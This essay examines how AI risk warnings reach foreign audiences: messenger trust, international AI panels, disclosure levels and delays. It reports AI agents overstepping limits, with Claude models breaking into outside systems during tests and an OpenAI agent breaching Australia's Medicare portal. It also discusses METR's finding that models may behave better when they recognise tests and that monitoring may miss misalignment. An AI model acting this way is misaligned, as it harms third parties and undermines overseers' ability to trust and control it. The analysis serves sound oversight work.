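Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of national security can make AI less safe. Both work at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry. Their main targets are AI companies and safety organisations, which they accuse of using a supposed arms race with China to justify putting unreliable models into military systems. They say these groups have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from engineering and stripped them of their meaning. As a result, they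 argue, the models do not meet the standards required of any other military system, and adversaries can exploit the weaknesses.

Khlaaf and West contrast this with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped found modern risk analysis during the Cold War. He proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths per million people a year, roughly the level of risk people accept in everyday life. He also thought that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept.

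American engineers developed these strict standards during a nuclear arms race, which is good evidence that a country in an arms race can maintain them. The example also weakens the broader claim that security framing lowers standards. Some other factor must also affect the outcome, perhaps whether regulators and legislators keep control of the threshold. Khlaaf and West rely on history and an analysis of language, and do not compare similar systems built with and without security framing, so they are more convincing about how standards could fall than about how often they do.

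They are also too quick to treat warnings about AI as hype. The British institute has since measured what Mythos can do to a simulated network, and that result does not depend on anyone's view of an arms race. But it also makes their central worry more pressing, because an agency that believes it must beat a rival may use such a model before anyone has shown that it is reliable.

Their argument suggests that when a government warns about a rival's AI, people abroad can look at how that government treats its own. A government that holds its military models to a published standard and lets outsiders see the results gives some evidence that it cares about the danger. If a government exempts its agencies from the precautions it urges on others, foreign readers have reason to suspect that it is more worried about the rival than about the technology.

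## Choosing who delivers the warning

A hospital manager in Nairobi might hear that an AI model is dangerous from the company that built it, the American government, her own government, a professor at a local university or an international panel of scientists. Even if all five gave her the same facts, she would probably believe some more readily than others, as Hovland and Weiss's students did with claims about the atomic submarine. Anyone who wants the warning to reach her has to ask both whom she trusts and who has checked the claim, because a trusted messenger who has checked nothing can spread a false warning as easily as a true one.

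### Five possible messengers

| Messenger | What it can know at first hand | Whom it answers to | How soon it can speak | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Unreleased models and records of incidents | Investors, customers and home regulators | Hours | It profits from some warnings and some reassurances |
| Developer's government | Secret intelligence and what the developer must disclose | Its own voters or ruling party | Hours to weeks | It serves national interests and hides its evidence |
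| Audience's own government or safety institute | Local systems and any model it can get access to | Local voters or rulers | Days, if it has access | It often lacks access or skilled testers |
| Local scientists | Their own tests of models that are free to download | Universities and other scientists | Days for an opinion, months for a study | They may be speaking outside their speciality |
| International panel | Its members' own research | The governments that set it up, and other scientists | Months | It is slow and may blur disagreements |

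An organization that can give a warning quickly may still choose to delay it. For example, OpenAI waited about a month to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach.

A national AI safety institute is often the best choice to deliver a technical warning, provided it can test the model. Britain's AI Security Institute could report its own tests of Mythos. Germany's BSI had no access to the model, so it could have done little more than repeat what Anthropic said. Most countries are in a weaker position than Germany. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), most, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

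Institutes can partly make up for this by sharing work. In 2025, government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and other countries jointly tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. They found that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English for some kinds of harm. Kenyan officials who report such a result tell Kenyans something the developer may never have checked.

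The audience's own government has interests too. It has a reason to play down a danger in an American company's models if it hopes that company will build a data centre, or to exaggerate the danger if it is promoting a local rival. Local officials are also not always the more trusted messengers, as Pew's figures for Greece showed.

### Trust in scientists and chief executives

The largest recent study of trust in scientists is *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025), though it is not about AI. Between November 2022 and August 2023, the researchers gave the same translated online questionnaire to 71,922 people in 68 countries, which hold 79% of the world's population. Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and no country had low trust overall.

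The survey's twelve questions covered four qualities. Scientists scored 4.02 for competence, 3.58 for integrity, 3.55 for benevolence (concern for others' well-being) and 3.33 for openness to other views. While 78% of respondents thought scientists were qualified to do important research, 57% thought most of them were honest and 42% thought they paid attention to what others believed. A scientist who delivers an AI warning may therefore gain more trust by disclosing who pays for the work and staying to answer questions than by listing qualifications. The survey did not test this advice, but the advice fits the older distinction between expertise and trustworthiness.

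Scientists may also be able to reach both sides of a political divide. In 41 of the countries, Cologna and colleagues found no credible link between trust in scientists and whether people placed themselves on the left or the right. In countries such as Australia, trust in the US to regulate AI was far more partisan than that. The United States is one of the exceptions for trust in scientists, as conservatives there trusted them less than liberals did.

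Rankings of countries from this survey are unreliable, because the researchers' own checks showed that the same score may not mean the same level of trust in two countries. The results also may not apply to AI researchers. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* reports an American study in which trust varied considerably between professions. Perceived morality mattered most for trust in climatologists and other scientists who work on contentious subjects. AI is contentious, and many of its leading researchers work for companies that sell it, so people may trust them less than they trust scientists in general.

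In a 2026 survey, CARMA, a firm that measures media coverage for corporate clients, asked people in 19 countries whose voices they trusted when forming an opinion about AI. Academics came first, almost half of respondents trusted journalists, and chief executives were among the least trusted. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) combines this poll with an analysis of 6,006 news articles from January to June.

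News coverage gave commentators prominence in nearly the reverse order of public trust in them. Chief executives made up 30% of the leading commentators and other senior executives another 25%, compared with 14% for academics. (The summary puts chief executives at almost half, which contradicts the chart.) Elon Musk and Sam Altman accounted for 58% of the attention given to the ten most prominent executives. Someone in Jakarta who follows AI news will therefore hear most often from executives, whom the public tends to distrust.

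This is weak support for replacing a chief executive with a professor when the message is a warning. Sanchis found that chief executives were the most positive commentators, so people may distrust them because they seem to be selling something. People might react differently to an executive who said that his own product was dangerous. The samples were also small, with 300 respondents in most countries, which gives a margin of error of nearly six percentage points even with perfect random sampling. The report states a total of 6,300 people, but its country figures add up to 6,000, and its chart of trust gives no exact percentages. The ranking of academics above executives is plausible, especially as it fits the older research on motives, but the size of the gap is too uncertain to base a campaign on.

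### Foreign leaders and other foreign voices

A source cue is information about who is speaking, which can change belief even when the message stays the same. Political scientists have studied the effects of foreign speakers mostly in connection with war and diplomacy. In *Spinning the Globe?* (2009), Benjamin Goldsmith and Yusaku Horiuchi examined how visits by senior American officials affected foreign opinion of US policy in the years after the September 2001 attacks. Visits appeared to help at first, but after the invasion of Iraq damaged American credibility, the benefit faded and may even have reversed.

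Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Kelly Matush used a stronger design in *Does Public Diplomacy Sway Foreign Public Opinion?* (2021). They found visits by 15 leaders from nine countries that happened to take place while pollsters were already interviewing people in the host country. They compared people interviewed just before the visit began with people interviewed just after. Chance largely determined who was in each group, so any difference between the groups was probably due to the visit. Across 32,456 respondents in 38 countries, visits raised approval of the visiting leader, and the effect was larger when the media covered the leader's activities. Visitors from militarily stronger countries generally had no advantage.

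The content of a message can matter more than who delivers it. Agadjanian and Horiuchi (2020) showed people in Japan statements about American policy, varying both the policy and whether the statement was attributed to President Trump or an unnamed member of Congress. Attributing a statement to Trump made respondents view the US less favourably, but an uncooperative policy lowered their opinion more. American officials who worry that their president's reputation will undermine a warning might therefore do better to focus on what the warning asks of other countries.

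Foreign officials can also persuade people to oppose their own government's policy. Danny Hayes and Matt Guardino (2011) studied American television news before the Iraq war, when few leading Democrats spoke against the war and most of the prominent opposition came from foreign officials. They concluded that these foreign arguments had made Democratic and independent voters more likely to oppose the war. Their evidence is weaker than an experiment's, because other events were also changing opinion at the time.

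These four studies measured approval of a country, a leader or a policy, and none of them concerns AI. A person can approve of a visiting prime minister without believing what she says about a model's hacking ability. Still, the studies give some reason to expect that a foreign messenger will help only while the audience finds the messenger's country credible, and that no messenger will make a warning persuasive if it comes with an unwelcome demand.

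### The International AI Safety Report

Scientists can also speak jointly, and two international bodies now publish assessments of AI on behalf of many of them. Governments requested the older one, the International AI Safety Report, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the original procedure, under which governments have input but no veto.

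Each country that attended the summit may nominate one expert to an advisory panel, and the United Nations nominates another. The chair, not the governments, picks the writers. They draft the text, the advisers comment on it at two or more meetings, and the chair tries to get them to agree. If he fails, he decides what the text will say. An adviser who still objects to the near-final version can have the objection recorded in a footnote or an appendix. The British government wrote these rules for the first report only, but its *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice, which it updated in July 2025 during work on the second, still allows dissent to be recorded.

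Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published that second report in February. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A combined draft then went to the national nominees, a group of senior advisers, campaign and research groups, and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers took up comments "where appropriate". The nominees gave technical feedback only, so China's nomination of an adviser does not mean the Chinese government agrees with the findings. The printed list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, although many of the writers work at American universities.

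The chair and writers control the report's content, while the secretariat handles administration. This limits British influence, even though nine of the secretariat's fourteen members work for Britain's AI Security Institute and the British state owns the copyright. Bengio's power as chair is a more serious reason for caution, because he has warned publicly about extinction for years and the original rules let him choose the writers and settle the wording. But an adviser who thinks he has exaggerated a danger has the right to say so in a footnote, which limits this power.

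### The UN scientific panel

The UN panel gives governments more say in choosing its scientists. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 members who serve as individuals for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. One of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country. The panel may not deal with military AI, so it can't help people judge warnings about autonomous weapons.

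More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN's artificial intelligence panel. Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, and he recommended 40 of them to the General Assembly. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that 117 countries approved the list on 12 February 2026, the US and Paraguay opposed it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's powers. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said had close ties to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

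Governments lose control of the text once the members take their seats. They can question the co-chairs at the General Assembly up to twice a year, but the United Nations says the findings are not subject to its review or approval. On 3 March, the members elected as co-chairs Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The members then met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online, and released their preliminary report on 1 July. Three staff from the United Nations University helped draft it and answered to the panel on content.

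How the panel handles disagreement among its members is much less clear than in Bengio's other report. Before the members started work, Britain's delegate urged them to agree on a procedure for handling differences of opinion and to publish it. Their report presents a "broad consensus" and adds that members need not endorse every point, but it does not identify the disputed points. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticise the report for smoothing over disagreement. They point out that the panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so hostility to the idea of a panel does not explain the criticism.

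Tucker and colleagues are right that readers need to know how many members agree. If 39 members think a risk is serious and one does not, "broad consensus" is a fair description. If 25 think so and 15 have doubts, the phrase is misleading, and a government in Accra cannot tell which split it describes. Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and did not publish its members' declarations of interest. They say that none of this is evidence of undue influence. Without the missing information, though, outsiders cannot rule it out.

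### How the climate panel differs

Governments have far more power over the best-known reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research since 1988. They nominate many of the authors, and a committee of elected scientists chooses among the nominees. The authors write long chapters, which experts and governments review. Government delegates then meet the authors and approve a short summary for policymakers line by line. The delegates decide by consensus, so one delegation can hold up a sentence. The authors can reject a change that contradicts the chapters, but they cannot keep a sentence that a government refuses to accept.

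In 2014, the economist Robert Stavins, who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had cut about three quarters of the text on that subject from the summary during this process. Most of the contested material remained in the full chapter, which few ministers read.

In return, governments find it hard to disown what they have approved. In 2021, delegates from both oil-exporting countries and small island states accepted as "unequivocal" that humans had warmed the planet, so a sceptical voter in any of those countries could learn that her own government had agreed. No government has approved any sentence in either AI report. The US government can dismiss the UN panel's findings as the work of a body it voted against, though it also had no chance to delete any of them.

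The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise in which an advisory council could amend the UN report by a two-thirds majority, with notes of dissenting opinions. On a council of 30, no single country could have blocked a finding, but any 20 together could have rewritten one. For warnings about AI, this looks worse than requiring no government approval, because the US and China would each have had strong reasons to gather votes to soften what the report said about their own companies.

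### Whether shared authorship makes people believe

There is no good evidence that the public is more likely to believe an AI warning when scientists from many countries sign it. Researchers have measured trust in scientists and executives, and reactions to foreign leaders. But none of the studies above compared people shown a warning signed by scientists from one country with people shown the same warning signed by scientists from many.

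The closest evidence comes from other subjects. Bojana Većkalov and colleagues (2024) told people in 27 countries that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Respondents' estimates of the agreement rose considerably, and their own belief rose slightly. The message was about how many scientists agreed, not where they came from. In a 2011 survey experiment by Joseph Grieco and colleagues, endorsement by the UN Security Council or NATO increased Americans' support for military action, but the experiment measured support for a policy rather than belief in a factual claim.

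A careful reader still has a reason to take a group of mixed nationality more seriously. The UN panel has two American and two Chinese members, and if all four accept that a danger is real, national rivalry is unlikely to explain the finding. They could all be making the same mistake, though, since they read much the same research.

The two AI reports also share contributors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other. Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. The UN report cites that report repeatedly. A newspaper would be exaggerating if it wrote that two international panels had independently reached the same conclusion.

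### Borrowed evidence, delay and missing countries

A local messenger, like any outside body, adds little independent evidence if she only repeats the developer's results. If a Kenyan professor presents Anthropic's figures and they are wrong, her reputation will have helped the error spread. She adds more evidence if she chooses the test and runs it herself, and she can at least tell people whether she did.

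International panels have the same weakness. Tucker and colleagues note that the UN panel warns about developers assessing their own systems, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them when it describes what AI can do. For example, the panel cites Anthropic's technical report on Mythos. Members have little choice, because their task is to summarise existing research and developers produce much of it.

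Delay is another real cost. The planning phase for the 2026 International AI Safety Report began in February 2025, a year before publication. Anthropic announced Mythos two months after the report came out. The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, a figure that is a year old when people read it is too low by a factor of

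2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 to 2^(12/4) = 8.

Both bodies can publish shorter updates between their main reports, and the UN panel produced its preliminary assessment within four months of its first meeting. That is quick for a group of 40 scientists, but too slow to help someone who has to repair a server this week. A panel is better suited to slower-moving questions on which an audience needs to know how far experts agree, such as whether developers' safety methods are keeping up with their models.

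Poorer countries are badly under-represented among the writers of the International AI Safety Report. None of the 33 writers named in 2026 is listed with an institution in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Countries such as Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Brazil nominated advisers, who could comment on a draft but did not write it. The UN panel is much more representative. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, according to Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. Eight of them are African, which is close to Africa's share of the world's population.

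Nationality is an imperfect measure, because some of these members have built their careers abroad. Adji Bousso Dieng, whom the UN lists under Senegal, teaches at Princeton, and Rita Orji of Nigeria teaches in Canada. They may still notice risks that their colleagues miss and be persuasive at home. But a seat on a panel does not give a laboratory in Dakar access to a closed model, and without that access, people in Senegal still depend on tests done elsewhere.

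### Messengers for Nairobi and Berlin

The American agency that wants hospitals in Nairobi and Berlin to fix a dangerous flaw needs messengers who can act within days, which rules out both international panels. In Berlin, the BSI is the obvious choice because it has skilled staff and doesn't have the disadvantage of being American. The agency should give the BSI enough detail to reproduce the attack before asking it to say anything, and accept that the BSI may conclude the danger is smaller than the Americans think.

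No government has a clear advantage in trust in Nairobi, so a messenger's ability to check the warning matters more than its nationality. Kenya's national computer incident response team or security researchers at a local university could try the attack on a copy of a hospital's system and show managers the result. If neither has time, the agency can still send its warning directly, with instructions for a harmless test.

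## Deciding what evidence to release and when to tell other countries

The American agency that wants hospitals in Nairobi and Berlin to fix a flaw has to decide how much to give its messengers to pass on, from a single sentence to the complete attack. Sending more lets people check more, but it may also help attackers break in and show rivals how the agency works. The agency also has to decide when to send the warning, because waiting will improve its evidence but leave the hospitals exposed for longer.

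### Five levels of disclosure

| What the speaker releases | What a foreign reader can check | What the speaker risks |
|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | The speaker's record on similar claims | Very little, though attackers learn that there is something to look for |
| Summary of the evidence | Whether the names, dates and numbers fit together and match public facts | Visible mistakes, and hints about sources |
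| Method and error rates | Whether the test could support the conclusion, and how often it goes wrong | An outline for attackers, and useful ideas for rivals |
| Access for chosen outsiders | Who the outsiders are, what they saw and who could edit their report | Leaks, staff time and an unwelcome verdict |
| Full publication | Everything, by repeating the work | A working method in the hands of attackers and rivals |

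Chen Yixin's September warning about American models was close to a bare assertion, since he gave no example of an attack. The American advisory on distillation was a summary with enough detail for outsiders to notice that some of its dates could not be right.

In September 2026, Anthropic released some of its method for investigating break-ins by its Claude models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The models had broken into strangers' computer systems during security tests because a faulty set-up connected them to the internet, although they had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, or records of its models' activity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, but no others as serious.

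Readers in any country can work out how far to trust that result. Finding all four known incidents is some evidence that the search works, but a search with only a 50% chance of catching each incident would still find all four one time in sixteen. The result therefore suggests that such incidents were rare, but it doesn't show that there were exactly four. Anthropic also used one of its own models to judge other models' transcripts, and those models might share the judge's blind spots.

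Publishing all the evidence removes the need to trust anyone, but it is irreversible. When the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's EternalBlue tool, the WannaCry attack followed within a month. A government or developer with dangerous evidence does better to release some of it first and more as people repair their systems. But readers abroad then cannot tell whether it is withholding dangerous details or has none.

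The agency could instead send hospitals a harmless test for the flaw. A manager who runs it learns whether her system is exposed, which matters more to her than how the agency found out. Skilled attackers may be able to work out the attack from the test, so this approach only delays them, perhaps by just days.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Companies with commercial secrets usually compromise by giving access to chosen outsiders. METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, California, has reviewed Anthropic's claims several times on these terms. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discusses three dangers: misalignment (a model acting on aims that its developers did not intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The public version has redactions, and the blogger Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that its readers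 have to presume that Anthropic did not leave out the worst.

METR's staff read the fuller internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied on that document alone and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept every conclusion.

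In its case on misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment, and that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low as of July 2026, but it based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause one, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training.

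Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the methods would report a low risk with probability 0.9 when the risk is low and 0.6 when it is high. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5, so a report of low risk is weak evidence that the risk is low. Anthropic acknowledged in the report that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

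The outside reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. Finding such gaps is the main benefit of giving outsiders access, because a company can write a misleading summary in which every sentence is true. METR's agreement about the level of risk depends on models being too weak to do catastrophic harm, so it will expire sooner than a lasting safeguard would.

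In November METR published a much deeper study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks interviewing some fifteen Anthropic employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Including other developers' models in the benchmark analysis lowered that part of the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

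Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR had restricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. Anthropic could also redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. METR had gone further in March, when it judged the redactions against four criteria for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

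The study also exposed a gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it told its reviewers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the version for reviewers, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

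The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

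Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for its findings to be trusted. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is too small, too close to Anthropic and dependent on access that the company can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a work centre with some of those employees. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who may not audit people they have lived with or dated. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November study but accepted free use of its models.

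Gyges is right that METR cannot do what a bank regulator does, but METR has published findings that a captured reviewer would probably have softened. In a May review of the February risk report, METR (2026) accepted that catastrophe from automated research was very unlikely, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. A reader in Jakarta who worries about METR's friendships can reasonably give more weight to its criticisms than to its agreement, since friendship is unlikely to explain the criticisms.

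The prospect of a review can also make a company search its records more thoroughly. Anthropic reported three of the four break-ins on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting records for METR, it found the transcripts that contained the fourth.

METR's terms have since improved. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports for a Japanese audience that on 15 October Anthropic announced near-employee access for six METR staff, including company hardware and office space, and said it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic kept the right to redact in the November study. For people outside the United States, METR is still one American organisation checking another, and giving a German or Kenyan evaluator the same access would add more assurance than giving it to a seventh METR employee.

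### Russia's invasion of Ukraine and dated predictions

An intelligence agency can rarely let outsiders inspect its evidence, because exposing a source may get someone killed. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and Britain instead published predictions that other countries could soon check against events.

On 3 December 2021 The Washington Post reported, citing American officials and an unclassified intelligence document, that Russia was planning an offensive as soon as early 2022 with up to 175,000 troops. In January, American officials said that Russia had positioned operatives to stage a fake attack as a pretext, and Britain named a former Ukrainian member of parliament whom it said Moscow was considering as a puppet leader. On 17 February 2022 Antony Blinken, the US Secretary of State, told the UN Security Council that he expected Russia to manufacture a pretext,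 hold theatrical emergency meetings, fire missiles and then send in troops, with Kyiv among the targets. Vladimir Putin held a televised meeting of his security council four days later, and Russia attacked with missiles and troops on 24 February.

Blinken revealed none of his sources, but a listener in any country could compare the sequence of events he forecast with the news. Suppose she had thought it equally likely that the agencies had good sources and that they were exaggerating. If such a forecast would come true with probability 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, the likelihood ratio is 4, and the invasion should have raised her confidence that the sources were good from 50% to 80%.

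Many people disbelieved the warnings until the last day, for several reasons. Blinken acknowledged one when he referred to earlier intelligence that had not held up. On 3 February Matt Lee, a reporter for the Associated Press, had asked for evidence of an alleged Russian plan to film a fake atrocity with actors. When Ned Price, the State Department's spokesperson, pointed to the statement he had just made, Lee replied that it was not evidence.

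French and German officials could see the same troops in commercial satellite photographs but read Putin's intentions differently. Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, told Le Monde afterwards that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would do Russia too much harm. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had complained in January that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy, so he had a reason to play down the danger, whatever he privately believed.

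Precise dates also gave sceptics something to mock. Newspapers cited officials who named 16 February as a possible date for the invasion. When the day passed without one, the Russian foreign ministry's spokesperson asked Western media for the year's schedule of invasions so she could plan her holiday. A forecast that gave a period and a probability would have been harder to ridicule and easier to score for accuracy.

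American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days of Russia's invasion, but it held. The agencies' record in early 2022 is good evidence that they could learn Russia's plans, but not that they could judge how a war would go. Similarly, if an agency correctly predicts an attack with an AI model next spring, that will be little evidence that its predictions about AI in 2035 are reliable.

Some warnings prevent the event they predict, which makes them hard to verify. The fake atrocity film never appeared, and the public still cannot tell whether publicity made Russia drop the plan or the plan never existed. A warning that persuades hospitals to repair a flaw is hard to verify for the same reason. The agency can address this by also predicting something the repairs will not prevent, such as independent researchers finding the same flaw by March.

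The agency can also prove later what it had written at the time. It puts its evidence in a file, adds a long random string so that nobody can guess the contents, and runs the file through a hash function to produce a short code, which it publishes. It is practically impossible to recover the file from the code or to make a different file that gives the same code. Once hospitals have repaired their systems, the agency publishes the file, and anyone can recalculate the code. This proves that the agency had written those words by that date, but not that they were true. A dishonest agency could also publish codes for several contradictory predictions and later reveal only the correct one, so readers should ask it to publish the files behind all its codes.

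### Experiments on stating doubts and drawbacks

Officials often leave doubts out of a warning because they fear that people will stop believing it. In 2002, for example, American officials cut "we judge" from the public paper on Iraq. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants saw facts such as unemployment figures with no mention of uncertainty, with a numerical range, or with a statement in words that the figure was uncertain.

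People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the researchers described the uncertainty in words instead of giving a range. An agency would therefore do better to write that a model's attacks succeeded in "between 4 and 7 of every 10 attempts" than that its success rate "remains somewhat uncertain". The finding may not extend to estimates of human extinction, because their ranges mostly reflect experts' judgement instead of a known sampling method like the one behind unemployment figures.

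Admitting a drawback is harder than giving a range, because it gives people a reason to refuse what the speaker wants. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021), Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues showed more than 13,000 Americans and Danes either vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine or open ones that disclosed good or bad features. Disclosing bad features made people less willing to take the vaccine, but left them with more trust in the health authorities than vague reassurance did. The vague messages did not increase acceptance, and people who read them were more inclined to believe conspiracy theories.

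There is therefore a trade-off between acceptance now and trust later only when the truth includes bad news, and even then vagueness is a poor alternative. Petersen and colleagues measured responses straight after people read a message, so they could not follow trust through a second or third health scare. A smaller experiment by Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022) came closer. They showed 328 people in Britain either a confident announcement about a vaccine's effectiveness or one that stated the uncertainty, and then gave both groups contradictory information. Willingness to take the vaccine fell further among those who had read the confident announcement.

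None of these experiments involved AI or varied the speaker's nationality, but their results still favour telling hospitals about a repair's side effects. Some managers will put off a repair if they are told that installing it will take scanners offline for two hours. But if the agency doesn't tell them, they will find out during the repair and be slower to install the next one.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

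Even a company that states its evidence and doubts perfectly can tell people too late. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model broke into Medicare's statistics portal, having already failed to get unpublished medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. This table shows the days since the break-in, based on the documents in Information Age and, for the last two rows, press reports from the time.

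| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at the agency see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the security hole | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of it | 92 |
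| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

More than half of the delay, 54 days, passed before anyone at OpenAI noticed the breach. The company found it while reviewing billions of agent runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Only closer monitoring of its agents could have shortened those 54 days, because a rule on prompt notification cannot make a company report a breach it has not found.

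OpenAI chose to wait another 29 days before reporting the breach. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It eventually sent a five-paragraph email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, had met Sam Altman earlier in September and said that Altman had not mentioned the breach.

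Australian officials account for the last 14 of the 97 days. The agency took four days to confirm the hole after seeing the email, and the prime minister's office heard four days after that. In emails among the tabled documents, staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports Anthony Albanese's anger at the company, and *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) describes how he raised the case in a speech at the United Nations and with Altman. His complaint about OpenAI was fair, despite his own government's delay.

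The delay mattered even if the agent did little harm. The portal let anyone run instructions on the server without a password, and it stayed open to other intruders for a month after OpenAI knew. On 12 August, OpenAI could have sent a short, useful notice identifying the server, the time of the break-in and how the agent got in. It could have acknowledged that it did not yet know what the agent had read, and included an engineer's telephone number. Services Australia could then have closed the hole while OpenAI went on investigating.

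Selective disclosure also made one fact look more doubtful than it was. Prime Minister Albanese had said that the agent wrote files to a government server. On 24 September, Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) described this as an allegation that OpenAI's published account did not corroborate. But two weeks earlier, OpenAI had told Services Australia by email that the model had created a small test file there. Readers of the public account could have concluded that Albanese was exaggerating.

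Early notices contain more mistakes. When Anthropic announced its own three break-ins in July, it missed a fourth because it had searched quickly in order to disclose them fast. It published a correction six weeks later. People who receive an early warning should expect corrections, and the sender can prepare them by listing what it has not yet checked. A source that warns early and corrects itself within weeks is more useful to a hospital than one that waits until its information is complete.

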